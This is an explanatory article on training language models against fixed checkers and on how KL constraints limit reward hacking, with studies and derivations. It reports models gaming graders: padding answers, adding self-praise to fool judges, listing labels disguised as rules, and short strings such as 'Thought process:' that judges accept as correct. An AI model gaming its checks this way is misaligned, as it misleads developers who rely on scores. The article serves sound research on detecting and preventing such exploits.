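# Training a text generator against a fixed checker: how the checker is exploited and what a KL constraint does about it

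## The generator, the checker and the reference model

Developers often train a language model against an automatic scorer. The model writes many outputs, the scorer grades each one, and a training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The language model is called the *generator* (in reinforcement learning, the "policy"), and formally it is a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The scorer is called the *checker*, or verifier, and it is a *fixed checker* if nobody retrains or corrects it during training. A fixed checker costs little to run and can grade far more outputs than people have time to read, but it grades some of them too highly, and training tends to push the generator towards those. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, in most cases the generator before training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,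 a quantity from information theory, measures this movement.

An output's *true quality* is how well it meets the intended standard. A summary of a forum post, for example, should be accurate, cover what matters in the post and read well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers rated summaries of Reddit posts on these qualities. A checker only approximates true quality, so there will be *accepted errors*, outputs that it scores highly although they fail the standard. In one of the study's posts, a 28-year-old man says he would like to learn gymnastics. A generator that had trained too long against its checker summarised this as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continued in that style for several more lines. The summary keeps the gist, but no person would write it that way. The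 checker's score does not reveal such failures, so finding them takes an *audit*, a trusted judgement of true quality on a sample of outputs, made independently of the checker.

### Four kinds of checker

A *reward model* is a checker learned from human preferences. People read a post with two summaries and pick the better one, and a language model that outputs a single number learns from these choices to give the preferred summary the higher number. It reads the whole post and summary, so it can learn almost anything that influenced their choices. In 97.2% of cases, the larger reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* preferred the original summary to a version with the participants' roles reversed. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with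 76.4% for people.

A reward model also reproduces its labellers' oversights. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instruction about copying. The resulting generator copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time, and labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. The human judgements themselves had missed the intended standard. A frozen checker was not the cause, since the team kept retraining the reward model during these runs.

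A *classifier* measures something narrower. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used one that estimates the probability that a source text entails a summary, meaning that the summary follows from it. It does not measure whether the summary mentions anything important. On news articles, training raised the share of summaries that the classifier accepted from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters, who checked summaries of 100 articles against a stricter standard, found 27.3% fully supported before training and 56.6% after. Both figures rose by about 30 points, so training against an imperfect checker did make the summaries more accurate. The remaining errors were mostly ones the classifier could not detect. Of 39 summaries that the raters rejected after training, 28 contained a small invention, typically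 a name, number, place or job title absent from the article, and the classifier had accepted most of these.

A *rule* or *test suite* judges output by an explicit procedure. For summaries the standard rule is ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. It measures only shared wording, so a good paraphrase scores badly. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a conventionally trained model, but on only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. In programming the rule is a set of unit tests, and in mathematics it is a comparison of final answers. These are more reliable than ROUGE, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the final answer ignores the steps that led to it,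 so a lucky guess with invented reasoning passes. Rules can also reject good work. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a rule that reads the last boxed answer in a mathematics solution with a hand audit of 200 solutions. The two disagreed on five solutions, all of which had correct answers that were not boxed.

A *language-model judge* is a language model with a grading prompt. Under the prompt for forum posts in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the judge picks whichever of two summaries better conveys the most important points without irrelevant detail, based on accuracy, coverage and coherence. As written, these criteria are close to the full human standard. Narrower criteria leave a more obvious gap between the judge's score and that standard. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser for the memory of AI agents, using a judge that scores how well hidden parts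 of the original can be reconstructed with the summary's help. That score alone may favour very long summaries, so the reward includes a length penalty.

Judges may also accept responses that have no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, its correct answer and an empty response of this kind. Two large open models of the time, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted the bare words "Thought process:" as correct in roughly 60% to 90% of cases. Newer judges can be much better. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 such strings on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and it accepted essentially one. But a judge's accuracy on normal answers is a poor guide to this weakness, because normal answers almost never look like these strings. Six of the seven judges Lyu and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy between 0.93 and 0.99 on a model's normal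 answers, yet one of those six accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems.

### Four ways to optimise against a checker

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses a reward model as the checker. In the summary example, the generator starts as a model that has already learned to summarise from human-written examples. It writes a summary for each post in a batch, the reward model gives each complete summary one number, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the generator's weights so that summaries with better-than-expected rewards become more likely. The reward that PPO receives usually has two parts:

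$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the post, *y* the summary, *r* the checker's score, π the generator and π_ref the reference model. The coefficient β weights the penalty, and a larger β keeps the generator closer to the reference model. If a language model compares the outputs instead of people, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

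*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the graded score with a binary one. The checker, which can be a rule or a language-model judge, receives a question, a response and usually a reference answer, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several responses to the same prompt (Lyu and colleagues drew eight) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response passes and the other seven fail, the one that passed is strongly reinforced, whether it solved the problem or exploited the checker.

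*Best-of-n* does not train the generator. The system draws *n* summaries of a post from the reference model, scores them with the checker and keeps the one with the highest score. This can still exploit the checker, because a larger *n* makes it more likely that at least one summary contains an error that the checker accepts with a very high score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tests this method with ROUGE and with reward models as the checker. Selection by ROUGE reached its best human rating after less optimisation than selection by the reward models, and that rating was substantially lower.

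*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of better and worse outputs, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. With a fixed checker, the developers collect two summaries of each post and let the checker mark the better one. Training then raises the probability of the better summary relative to the worse one, measuring both against the reference model's probabilities. β appears here too. Lambert describes it in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as controlling how strongly the preferences pull the generator away from the reference model. If the checker labels all the pairs in advance, its mistakes are already in the data when training begins.

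### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and overfitting

*Reward hacking* is training that raises the checker's score while true quality falls. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to train past the point where true quality peaks, although the checker's score still rises. The second term describes a whole run, the early part of which may have been useful. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives a clear example. The researchers trained a series of generators against one reward model with different values of β and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

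Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, although people sometimes call both "overfitting". An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. As Lambert explains, an over-optimised model has improved at the measure, but the measure differs from the goal. If the summariser had overfitted to its training posts, scoring its summaries of new posts with the same checker would reveal it. Over-optimisation can go undetected in that test because the checker will accept the same kind of bad summary for a new post.

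The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a work on British monetary management, he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version, which Lambert credits to a 1996 essay by Hoskin, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For the summariser, the regularity is the link between a high score and a good summary. That link held for the kind of summary on which the developers built and tested the checker, but training changes the kind of summary that the summariser writes.

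### KL divergence and its direction

A KL constraint limits that change. For a given post, the KL divergence of the generator from the reference model is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the generator's probabilities to the reference model's, taken over the generator's own outputs. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

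Suppose a post has only three possible summaries, and training has moved half of the probability onto a garbled one that the checker scores highly.

| Summary | Reference model | Generator | Log-ratio | Generator probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.693 | −0.208 |
| Vague | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.668 | −0.134 |
| Garbled | 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.912 | 1.956 |

The last column adds up to 1.61 nats, and only the garbled summary's entry is positive. In the RLHF formula with β = 0.1, each garbled summary loses 0.39 points of reward, while each accurate one gains 0.07 because the generator now writes it less often than the reference model does. Whether losing 0.39 points is enough to discourage the garbled summary depends on how many points the checker awards it. The generator that best balances the two terms is a reweighted copy of the reference model.

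KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two models, so that the average runs over the reference model's outputs, gives only 0.64 nats for the same table, compared with 1.61 originally. The difference grows as the exploit becomes rarer in the reference model's outputs. If the reference model had given the garbled summary a probability of 0.0001 and the vague one the remainder, the original measure would rise to 3.91 nats, but the swapped one only to 0.69. The original measure suits the purpose because it heavily penalizes text that the reference model finds improbable. However, it penalizes lost variety only lightly. If the generator wrote the accurate summary every time, the original measure would be only 0.51 nats, while the swapped one would be infinite.

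Penalising improbable text is useful because checkers are often least reliable on it. The link is strongest for a reward model trained on comparisons of the reference model's own summaries, because it has rarely scored the kind of text that the reference model rarely writes. Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier was trained on a separate dataset, so distance from their reference model was a less reliable guide to where the classifier would fail.

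There are too many possible summaries to sum over, so the training code estimates the divergence from samples. It draws a summary from the generator, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) under each model, and takes the difference. Real values are much larger than those in the table because the differences add up across tokens. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 or 10 nats on passages of about 24 tokens. The generator that wrote the gymnastics summary had a divergence of about 250 nats. Aiming for a particular value is close to setting a *KL budget*, which is a cap on the divergence, whereas a constant β applies a fixed penalty per nat.

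### The origins of the constraint

The constraint entered language-model fine-tuning in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty to the reward in the form shown above. They credited earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. They wrote that the penalty encourages varied output and keeps the generator within the range where the reward model is valid. In their tasks of continuing a story in a given style, the labellers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also trained against a fixed classifier of positive and negative product reviews, and wrote that without a constraint this would produce incoherent text.

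A few months later, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) met the same problem in *Plug and Play Language Models*, using a method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It shifts the model's internal activations as the model writes, following the gradient of a small classifier (a discriminator) for a topic or a sentiment. They warned that without a constraint, this quickly produces unrealistic "fooling examples" as the text moves into regions of low probability. To counter this, they added a KL term between the modified and unmodified models' predictions and blended the two sets of predictions before choosing each token.

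According to Lambert, a KL penalty against a reference model is still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, but many RLVR recipes for reasoning now omit the KL term.

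## How a generator learns to exploit a fixed checker

A training update reinforces an accepted error just as it would a correct answer with the same score. The checker affects which errors spread. Training against reward models has often produced padded answers, and training against language-model judges has produced answers that include praise of their own quality. In one set of logic puzzles, models trained with verifiable rewards listed the right labels without giving the rule behind them.

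### A reward model that favours length

*ODIN* (2024), a paper on RLHF, describes verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking in practice. After training, usually for helpfulness, models wrote longer responses that looked more detailed or better formatted but were no better in quality.

People often prefer a longer response because it contains more, and a reward model trained on their comparisons can learn to reward length itself. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had this bias. Even a small bias can affect training. Suppose the generator writes eight equally good summaries of a post. Length then determines which ones score above the group's average, the update makes long summaries more probable, and the next batch is a little longer. This continues as long as the reward model's reward for extra words exceeds its penalty for padding.

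ODIN counters length bias with a reward model that has two outputs, or "heads". One head learns the part of the preference that length explains, and the other learns the rest. The developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning, so its score doesn't count toward the generator's reward. The paper also compares training methods across a range of response lengths, because language models that evaluate the results also have a length bias.

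More recent exploits combine length with text aimed at a language-model judge. Many developers now have such a judge grade each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool this kind of judge.

### A language-model judge with a planted bias

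With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell exploitation from improvement. Nobody knows the true quality of every output, and the judge probably has several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias of their own. They used the model Qwen3.5-27B in two roles. In one it graded each answer against the rubric, and in the other it looked only for a chosen feature, such as a sentence in which the answer praises itself. The generator's reward was

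$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Because the team recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the total rose without any improvement in the rubric score.

They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two kinds of task: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. For each task they planted four biases, one per run, favoring particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. The generator learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the favored feature had both passed a threshold.

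| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio before onset | Onset (training step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

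Without a planted bias, training raised the score on IFBench, used for the instruction runs, from 31.7 to 33.3, and the score on HealthBench, used for the health runs, from 42.8 to 47.4. All three instruction runs with a planted bias left the generator worse than before training. The health results were more mixed. The self-praise run scored 6.7 points below the untrained model, but the runs with particular words and with phrases of blessing ended slightly above it, so in those two the exploit only reduced the improvement from training.

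In the self-praise runs, the generator added a postscript saying that its answer met the user's needs or followed the instructions. In the instruction run with a planted preference for particular words, it repeated "empower" and phrases built around it. Several automated detectors also found in this run's log that answers grew longer, so the old length exploit had reappeared alongside the planted one.

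The odds ratio in the table, which compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, helps explain the timing. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Within each task, exploitation began later for features with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that tends to appear in successful answers spreads with them, while self-praise was at first more common in unsuccessful answers and had to spread through the bonus alone. With three runs per task, this evidence is only suggestive, although the pattern held when the team changed the size of the bonus.

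How fast an exploit grew after onset depended more on how easily the generator could produce it. When the team asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the required format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. The format exploit was the only one that spread slowly. The team suspects that in the two runs without exploitation, the rewarded feature was too rare for the generator to discover in the time available.

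The same divergence occurs without a planted bias, which is cruder than most natural biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics and had a stronger judge grade the results. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses.

A second judge does not always detect the exploit, however. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the generator trained towards self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same habits. An audit by a different language model is independent only to the extent that its biases differ from those of the original checker.

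### A rule that checks only the labels

Flattery doesn't raise the score from a rule-based checker, but such a checker can still check less than the task requires. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains and their cars, labels some trains eastbound and the others westbound, and asks for a short rule that explains the labels. A correct answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. Because a correct rule can take many equivalent forms, a common checker applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that each one gets the right label, rather than comparing the text with a model answer.

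GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered one puzzle with a list:

`eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1). ... eastbound(train9).`

The labels are correct, but the answer contains no rule. GPT-5 gave a less obvious version of the same thing:

`eastbound(T):- has_car(T,car0_1); ...; has_car(T,car10_1).`

In this notation, ":-" means "if" and a semicolon means "or". The answer is written as a rule, but each car it names belongs to one particular train, so the answer is still a list of trains.

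To separate lists from real rules, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car but left their properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works, while a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one. Each model answered 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty.

| Model | Real rules, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
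|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest puzzles, the original check would misleadingly rank GPT-5 nano above GPT-5. GPT-5 nano found a real rule only 3% of the time, but its shortcuts would bring its pass rate to about 77%, compared with 50% for GPT-5. Shortcuts were concentrated on the harder puzzles, and GPT-5 mini used more of them when it had more computation for reasoning.

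None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR used a shortcut. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models and the groups differ in other ways. Some models trained with RLVR, such as OLMo-3 32B, also used no shortcuts. The closest comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same set-up but longer RLVR training and produced 13 shortcuts.

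A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the cause. It compared two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, each trained on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. When the original check was the reward, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the renamed check was the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one small model and one type of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the checker, so the original check must have caused the shortcuts.

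Helff and colleagues are particularly concerned about the disguised lists, which they take as a sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. The check in these puzzles creates no such pressure, since it also accepts a plain list. GPT-5 may have been trained against stricter checkers, or it may have kept the form of a rule simply because it was asked for one.

### How training spreads an accepted error

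All these cases follow the same steps. At the start, most outputs are the kind the developers built the checker for, so its scores are fairly reliable. For example, the check on the train puzzles works well if every answer is an attempt at a general rule.

The generator samples many outputs, and a few of them are errors that the checker accepts. It can produce these errors without understanding the checker. For instance, it may list examples because it failed to find a rule, or end with a remark about its own answer because some of its training text does.

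Next, the update reinforces these outputs. GRPO usually takes the difference between a response's reward and its group's average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. A single pass among eight responses therefore receives a weight of about 2.65, while each of seven passes receives about 0.38. As a result, an accepted error is reinforced most strongly on prompts where the generator rarely finds a correct answer. Several correct rules may pass alongside a list on an easy train puzzle, but on a very hard one the list may be the only answer that earns a reward, which would help explain why shortcuts were so common there.

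Finally, the generator writes the error more often, so later batches contain more examples to reinforce. The early growth is easy to miss because a rare exploit barely affects the average score. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of an exploit by the same factor. If the exploit starts at a probability of 0.01%, its odds must grow about 100-fold to reach 1%, then about 100-fold again to reach 50%. About half of the updates needed to reach 50% therefore pass before the exploit accounts for even 1% of outputs. A sudden divergence hundreds of steps into a run, as in the train puzzles, can have begun much earlier.

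The checker's score does not directly reward natural writing. The generator writes naturally at first because it learned from human text, and it continues to do so only where the training updates do not change that habit. If the checker gives full marks to both a clear explanation and a bare list, and the list is easier to get right, training will favour the list.

### When accepted errors gain on correct answers

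Correct answers also pass the checker, so training reinforces them too, and errors take over only if they grow faster than correct answers do. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the condition under which this happens.

The analysis assumes a fixed checker that returns 1 or 0 and accepts every correct answer. Each output belongs to one of three groups: correct answers (*G*), accepted errors (*H*, for "hack") and rejected outputs (*N*). The probability of acceptance is *p*, and the share of accepted outputs that are errors is *q*. Training follows the exact gradient of *p*, in steps so small that they form a continuous path. Along this path *p* never falls, but *q* can rise or fall.

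For each group, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. It points in the direction in which the generator's weights would have to change to make that group more likely. The error share *q* grows exactly when

$$\underbrace{(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}}\;+\;\underbrace{q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\;>\;0$$

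The derivation is short. The ratio of errors to correct answers rises when the training gradient *g* favours errors over correct answers, that is, when $(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot g$ is positive. The gradient itself points towards the accepted outputs and away from the rejected ones:

$$g = p(1-p)\left[(1-q)\,\bar s_G + q\,\bar s_H - \bar s_N\right]$$

Substituting this expression for *g* gives the two terms above, multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is positive.

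*Hack bias* comes from the gradient contribution of incorrect outputs that the checker accepts. These errors make up a fraction *q* of the accepted outputs, so they contribute the same fraction of the gradient. Hack bias is never negative and, all else equal, increases with *q*, so a larger share of errors makes further growth in that share more likely.

*Correctness-to-hack leakage* is a side effect of learning to answer correctly. It is positive when weight changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. Suppose most rejected answers to the train puzzles contain mistakes in the logical notation. Learning the notation would make both real rules and lists more likely, and leakage would be positive if lists gained more. The odds ratios of Wang and colleagues may reflect something similar, since the planted features that accompanied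 good answers spread earliest. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning to answer correctly holds back accepted errors.

The simplest case has one prompt and three possible outputs, one from each group, each with its own weight. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so errors gain on correct answers only if they make up more than half of the accepted outputs. If a language model worked this way, a rare exploit would seldom overtake a common correct answer. But a language model uses the same weights for all its outputs, so an update from one output changes the probabilities of many others. When leakage is positive, even a tiny share of errors can grow.

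Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a simulation where they could set both terms. The simulation had eight prompts, with 48 possible responses to each. At the start of every run, the checker accepted two thirds of the outputs.

| Initial error share *q* | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Share of correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | Rises, then falls |
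| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | Falls |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 | Rises |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2| Rises briefly, then falls |

The first three rows differ only in the initial number of errors. The last two have the same share of errors as the second, but the team changed the features of the rejected responses, and this alone prevented the decline or made it start earlier. The initial number of errors is therefore not enough to predict how training will go, because the result also depends on what the generator learns from its failures.

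A growing error share does not always mean that true quality falls. The probability of a correct answer is *p*(1 − *q*), and it declines only when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot marks the rate of change. The left side is the loss from the shift towards errors, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the error share rises from 20% to 30%. Correct answers then increase slightly, from 48% to 49% of outputs. If the error share had risen to 40%, they would have fallen to 42%. The second row of the table shows how a run can pass from one situation to the other, with an early improvement that gives no warning of the later decline.

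The condition applies at one moment in training, and both of its terms change as the generator changes. It also leaves out the noise in sampled updates and assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, though many real checkers sometimes do.

### A checker that reads only two digits

To see whether the same thing happens in ordinary training, Moya and colleagues built a small task for a language model. The prompt gives six digits, each a 1 or a 2, and a table that replaces each digit with a pair. For example, if the table turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, then 122112 becomes 122121121221. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the checker reads only the last two. A random string of twelve 1s and 2s would pass the checker a quarter of the time and be correct one time in 4,096.

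The team also made the exploit easy to find. Every prompt includes a hint with the last two digits right and something earlier wrong, so a model that copies the hint will pass. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model, Qwen2-0.5B, on demonstrations that were 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the checker rejects. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with eight responses to each of two prompts per round, and repeated this with five random seeds.

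| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

These are averages on test prompts, and all five seeds moved in the same direction. A second starting mixture, with fewer rejected demonstrations, gave almost the same result. Acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%, while correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Anyone who saw only the checker's score would have thought the training was a near-perfect success. Each run used only 320 responses.

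All methods in the experiment were trained without a KL penalty (the appendix lists a coefficient of 0). The collapse therefore shows what GRPO can do when nothing holds the generator near its starting point, but the experiment doesn't establish whether a penalty would have prevented it. The starting model would also have been a poor reference for a penalty, since 39% of its answers were already wrong but accepted by the checker.

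The set-up is also much more favourable to exploitation than most real training. The developers had taught the model the exploit, put the material for it in every prompt, and started training when more of the accepted outputs were wrong than right. The result confirms that GRPO can replace correct answers with accepted errors very quickly once the errors are common. It does not show how often an exploit that starts out rare becomes that common.

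### An audit before training

Developers can check for common exploits before training. They draw outputs from the reference model on the prompts they plan to use, run the checker, and have a trusted judge examine a random sample of the outputs it accepts. The judge can be a person or a stricter procedure, such as the renaming test for the train puzzles. The training log cannot replace this check because it contains only the checker's verdicts, and Moya and colleagues prove that these cannot in general reveal errors the checker accepted.

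The audit estimates *q*, the error share at the start. In the two-digit task, a sample of 300 accepted answers would have contained about 169 errors, which is enough reason to fix the checker first. A sample with no errors only puts an upper bound on *q*. If a fraction ε of accepted outputs are errors, the chance that 300 independent samples contain none is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when ε is about 0.01, so finding no errors in 300 samples gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no errors, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single error among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

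The calculation requires independent samples. Outputs for the same prompt tend to share the same faults, so ten outputs for each of 30 prompts give the developers less information than one output for each of 300. The mix of prompts also matters, because a sample made up mostly of easy train puzzles would have missed most of the shortcuts. If the checker gives graded scores, it makes sense to sample more of the highest-scoring outputs, since training will favour those most.

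Even a well-designed audit can miss a flaw that a generator later learns to exploit. OLMo-3 7B produced no shortcuts in 1,000 answers, though only about 115 passed the check, all of them real rules. But when Helff and colleagues trained a closely related model against the same check in the controlled experiment on train puzzles, a gap between passing the check and finding a real rule opened after about 250 steps.

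Developers can look for rarer faults by testing the checker directly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this with fuzzing, a software-testing technique that runs a program on many constructed inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. For instance, a checker for code might run only the tests the generator can see, or treat printed text as proof that a program works. Fuzzing can expose such a fault even if the reference model almost never exploits it, but only if one of the constructed inputs triggers it.

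Both tests will miss some exploits. If an exploit appears in 1 of every 10,000 accepted outputs, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including it. In a training run that draws 1,000 accepted outputs per step, the same exploit will appear about once every ten steps.

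## What the KL constraint does to rare exploits

If an audit misses a rare exploit, the KL constraint may be the only thing limiting it during training. For a single prompt, we can calculate exactly the optimal generator under the constraint and the probability it gives to the exploit. That probability depends much more on how highly the checker scores the exploit than on how rare the exploit was before training.

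### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, the objective is the generator's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the RLHF reward averaged over the generator's outputs. To find the best generator, suppose for now that training can set each output's probability freely, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation, which handles that condition with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives

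$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Dividing by β and rearranging,

$$\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+c$$

where *c* is the same for every output. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, and *c* becomes the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

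So the best generator multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and renormalises. An output with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its score.

A zero derivative alone does not prove that this is a maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, settles the matter by rewriting the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\beta\left[\log Z-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

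The divergence on the right is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Any other generator scores β lower for each nat of divergence from π\*. When β is small, a generator can therefore be far from π\* and still score almost as well.

Comparing two outputs *a* and *b* removes *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

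At the optimum of the KL-constrained objective, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities has been multiplied by the exponential of their score difference divided by β. Halving β squares this factor, so a factor of 100 becomes 10,000.

### A penalty and a budget

With a KL budget, the developers maximise the average score among generators whose divergence is at most *K*. This gives the same family of optima as the KL penalty. For a given β, the penalised optimum π\* has some divergence *K*(β). If another generator had a higher average score and no more divergence, it would beat π\* on the penalised objective, which is impossible because π\* maximises that objective. So π\* is also the best generator under a budget of *K*(β).

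As β falls, *K*(β) rises from zero towards a ceiling of −log *m*, where *m* is the total probability the reference model assigns to the highest-scoring outputs. Each budget below the ceiling corresponds to one value of β, and a budget above it has no effect. Developers often use this correspondence without calculating it, by adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a target (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*).

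Doubling all the checker's scores allows more divergence under a fixed β but doesn't change the optimum under a fixed KL budget.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) is the evidence for each output, and π\* is the posterior. By Dymetman's identity, maximising the objective means finding the generator with the smallest KL divergence from that posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of an agent's states.

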